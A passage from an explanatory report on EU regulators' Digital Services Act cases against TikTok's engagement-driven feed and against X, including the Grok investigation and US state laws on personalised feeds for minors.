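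That is plausible for the main accusation, because a tester can watch weight-loss videos, press "not interested" and count how many more arrive. According to Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission says the button may not be enough to change the feed, because the algorithm puts viewing time ahead of people's choice to see less of something. Officials told journalists that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that TikTok's measures for varying it are ineffective. But they keep their test methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for them, which also prevents outside researchers from repeating the tests.

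TikTok called the accusations "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they distort its platform's architecture and its commitment to safety (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). The company also says it gives users direct and intuitive control over what they see.

TikTok's risk report for 2025 gives some support to the Commission. As Isola (2026) shows in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, the company acknowledged that repeated exposure to permitted videos could harm well-being. It included this risk in a broad category of "online engagement risks", along with dangerous challenges and comparing oneself with others. It rated the category as a whole medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them.

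As evidence for the lower rating, TikTok cited its removal of videos that broke the rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But its main safeguard against repetition applies to videos it leaves up. As Isola points out, removal figures can't show whether a user still receives a fifth video on the same theme. The report also measures user controls by how many people adopt them, without showing whether the controls change what those people see. A more useful metric would be the number of similar sensitive videos per hundred recommendations, with and without the safeguard.

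TikTok may have had the means to compute something like this. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on an internal review, which found that the company had kept a control group of about 10 per cent of users without changes meant to prevent repeated exposure. The group included a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. American senators demanded answers from the company in August 2026. A control group of that size can produce much stronger evidence about a safeguard than any outsider could collect, though it doesn't show what caused one death. Its existence also shows that the company knew of the risk and had a possible remedy, which is close to proof of a decision point.

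Among other changes, the Commission wants TikTok to rely more on users' explicitly stated preferences and to disable viewing time as an indicator for recommending videos. Disabling viewing time could mean setting its weight in the score to zero, no longer training the retrieval model on what people watch, or removing viewing from the history that the system uses to predict other actions. Setting the weight to zero might achieve little on its own. If someone lingers on weight-loss videos, the system may predict that they will like more of them, and those videos would still score well through the term for likes.

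Officials said the case had inspired part of the KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026. The proposal would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children. The word "solely" matters because a platform that added a survey prediction with a tiny weight would no longer rely only on engagement, though its feed might hardly change.

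### The proceedings against X

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the Act, but not for its recommender. The breaches included X's blue checkmarks, which regulators considered deceptive, and its limits on researchers' access to public data. Those limits make outside tests harder, because researchers who can't collect public posts have less to compare a feed with.

X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the US Justice Department applied to support the company in September 2026 and accused the Commission of regulatory overreach. The Commission says it is ready to defend the decision. In July it had approved X's action plan for complying with the rules, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

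The investigation of X's recommender is separate and still open. On 26 January 2026 the European Commission extended proceedings dating from December 2023 to examine how X manages the risks of its recommender systems. Its announcement, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), also covers a new investigation of the Grok chatbot, which people had used to make sexualised images of real people, including children. SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* adds that the extended proceedings cover X's switch to a Grok-based recommender. Officials announcing the TikTok findings in November described them as the first direct EU challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommender, so they had evidently not made such a finding against X by then.

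The Grok case also shows how a company can limit a risk assessment by choosing what it covers. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) notes that none of X's three annual reports mentioned the chatbot as a potential risk, although X had built it into the platform. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". In early December Vergnolle still treated the investigation as undecided and urged the Commission to stop platforms from leaving out integrated services at will. An assessment of the feed's ranking formula would have the same gap if it omitted the Grok-based classifiers, which assign some of the labels to posts.

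### State laws in the United States

American states have mostly restricted personalised feeds for minors instead of requiring companies to study them. California can enforce its parental-consent rule while the Ninth Circuit considers the platforms' appeal. New York passed a similar law in 2024. Its restrictions begin 180 days after the state attorney general's office finalises the rules it published in draft in September 2025. Alabama has reached a settlement with TikTok, but Commission officials told journalists that the settlement "does not go as deep" into the recommendation system as their own case.

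These laws regulate the information used to build a feed. A platform could comply by showing a teenager the most popular videos in the country, without using that teenager's history, and still show many videos about dieting. No company has to assess whether its feed does this.

In the United States, most of the evidence from inside companies about how they rank content has come from leaks, such as Frances Haugen's disclosures, and from litigation, such as the engineers' descriptions that Meta, Google and TikTok filed to challenge California's law.
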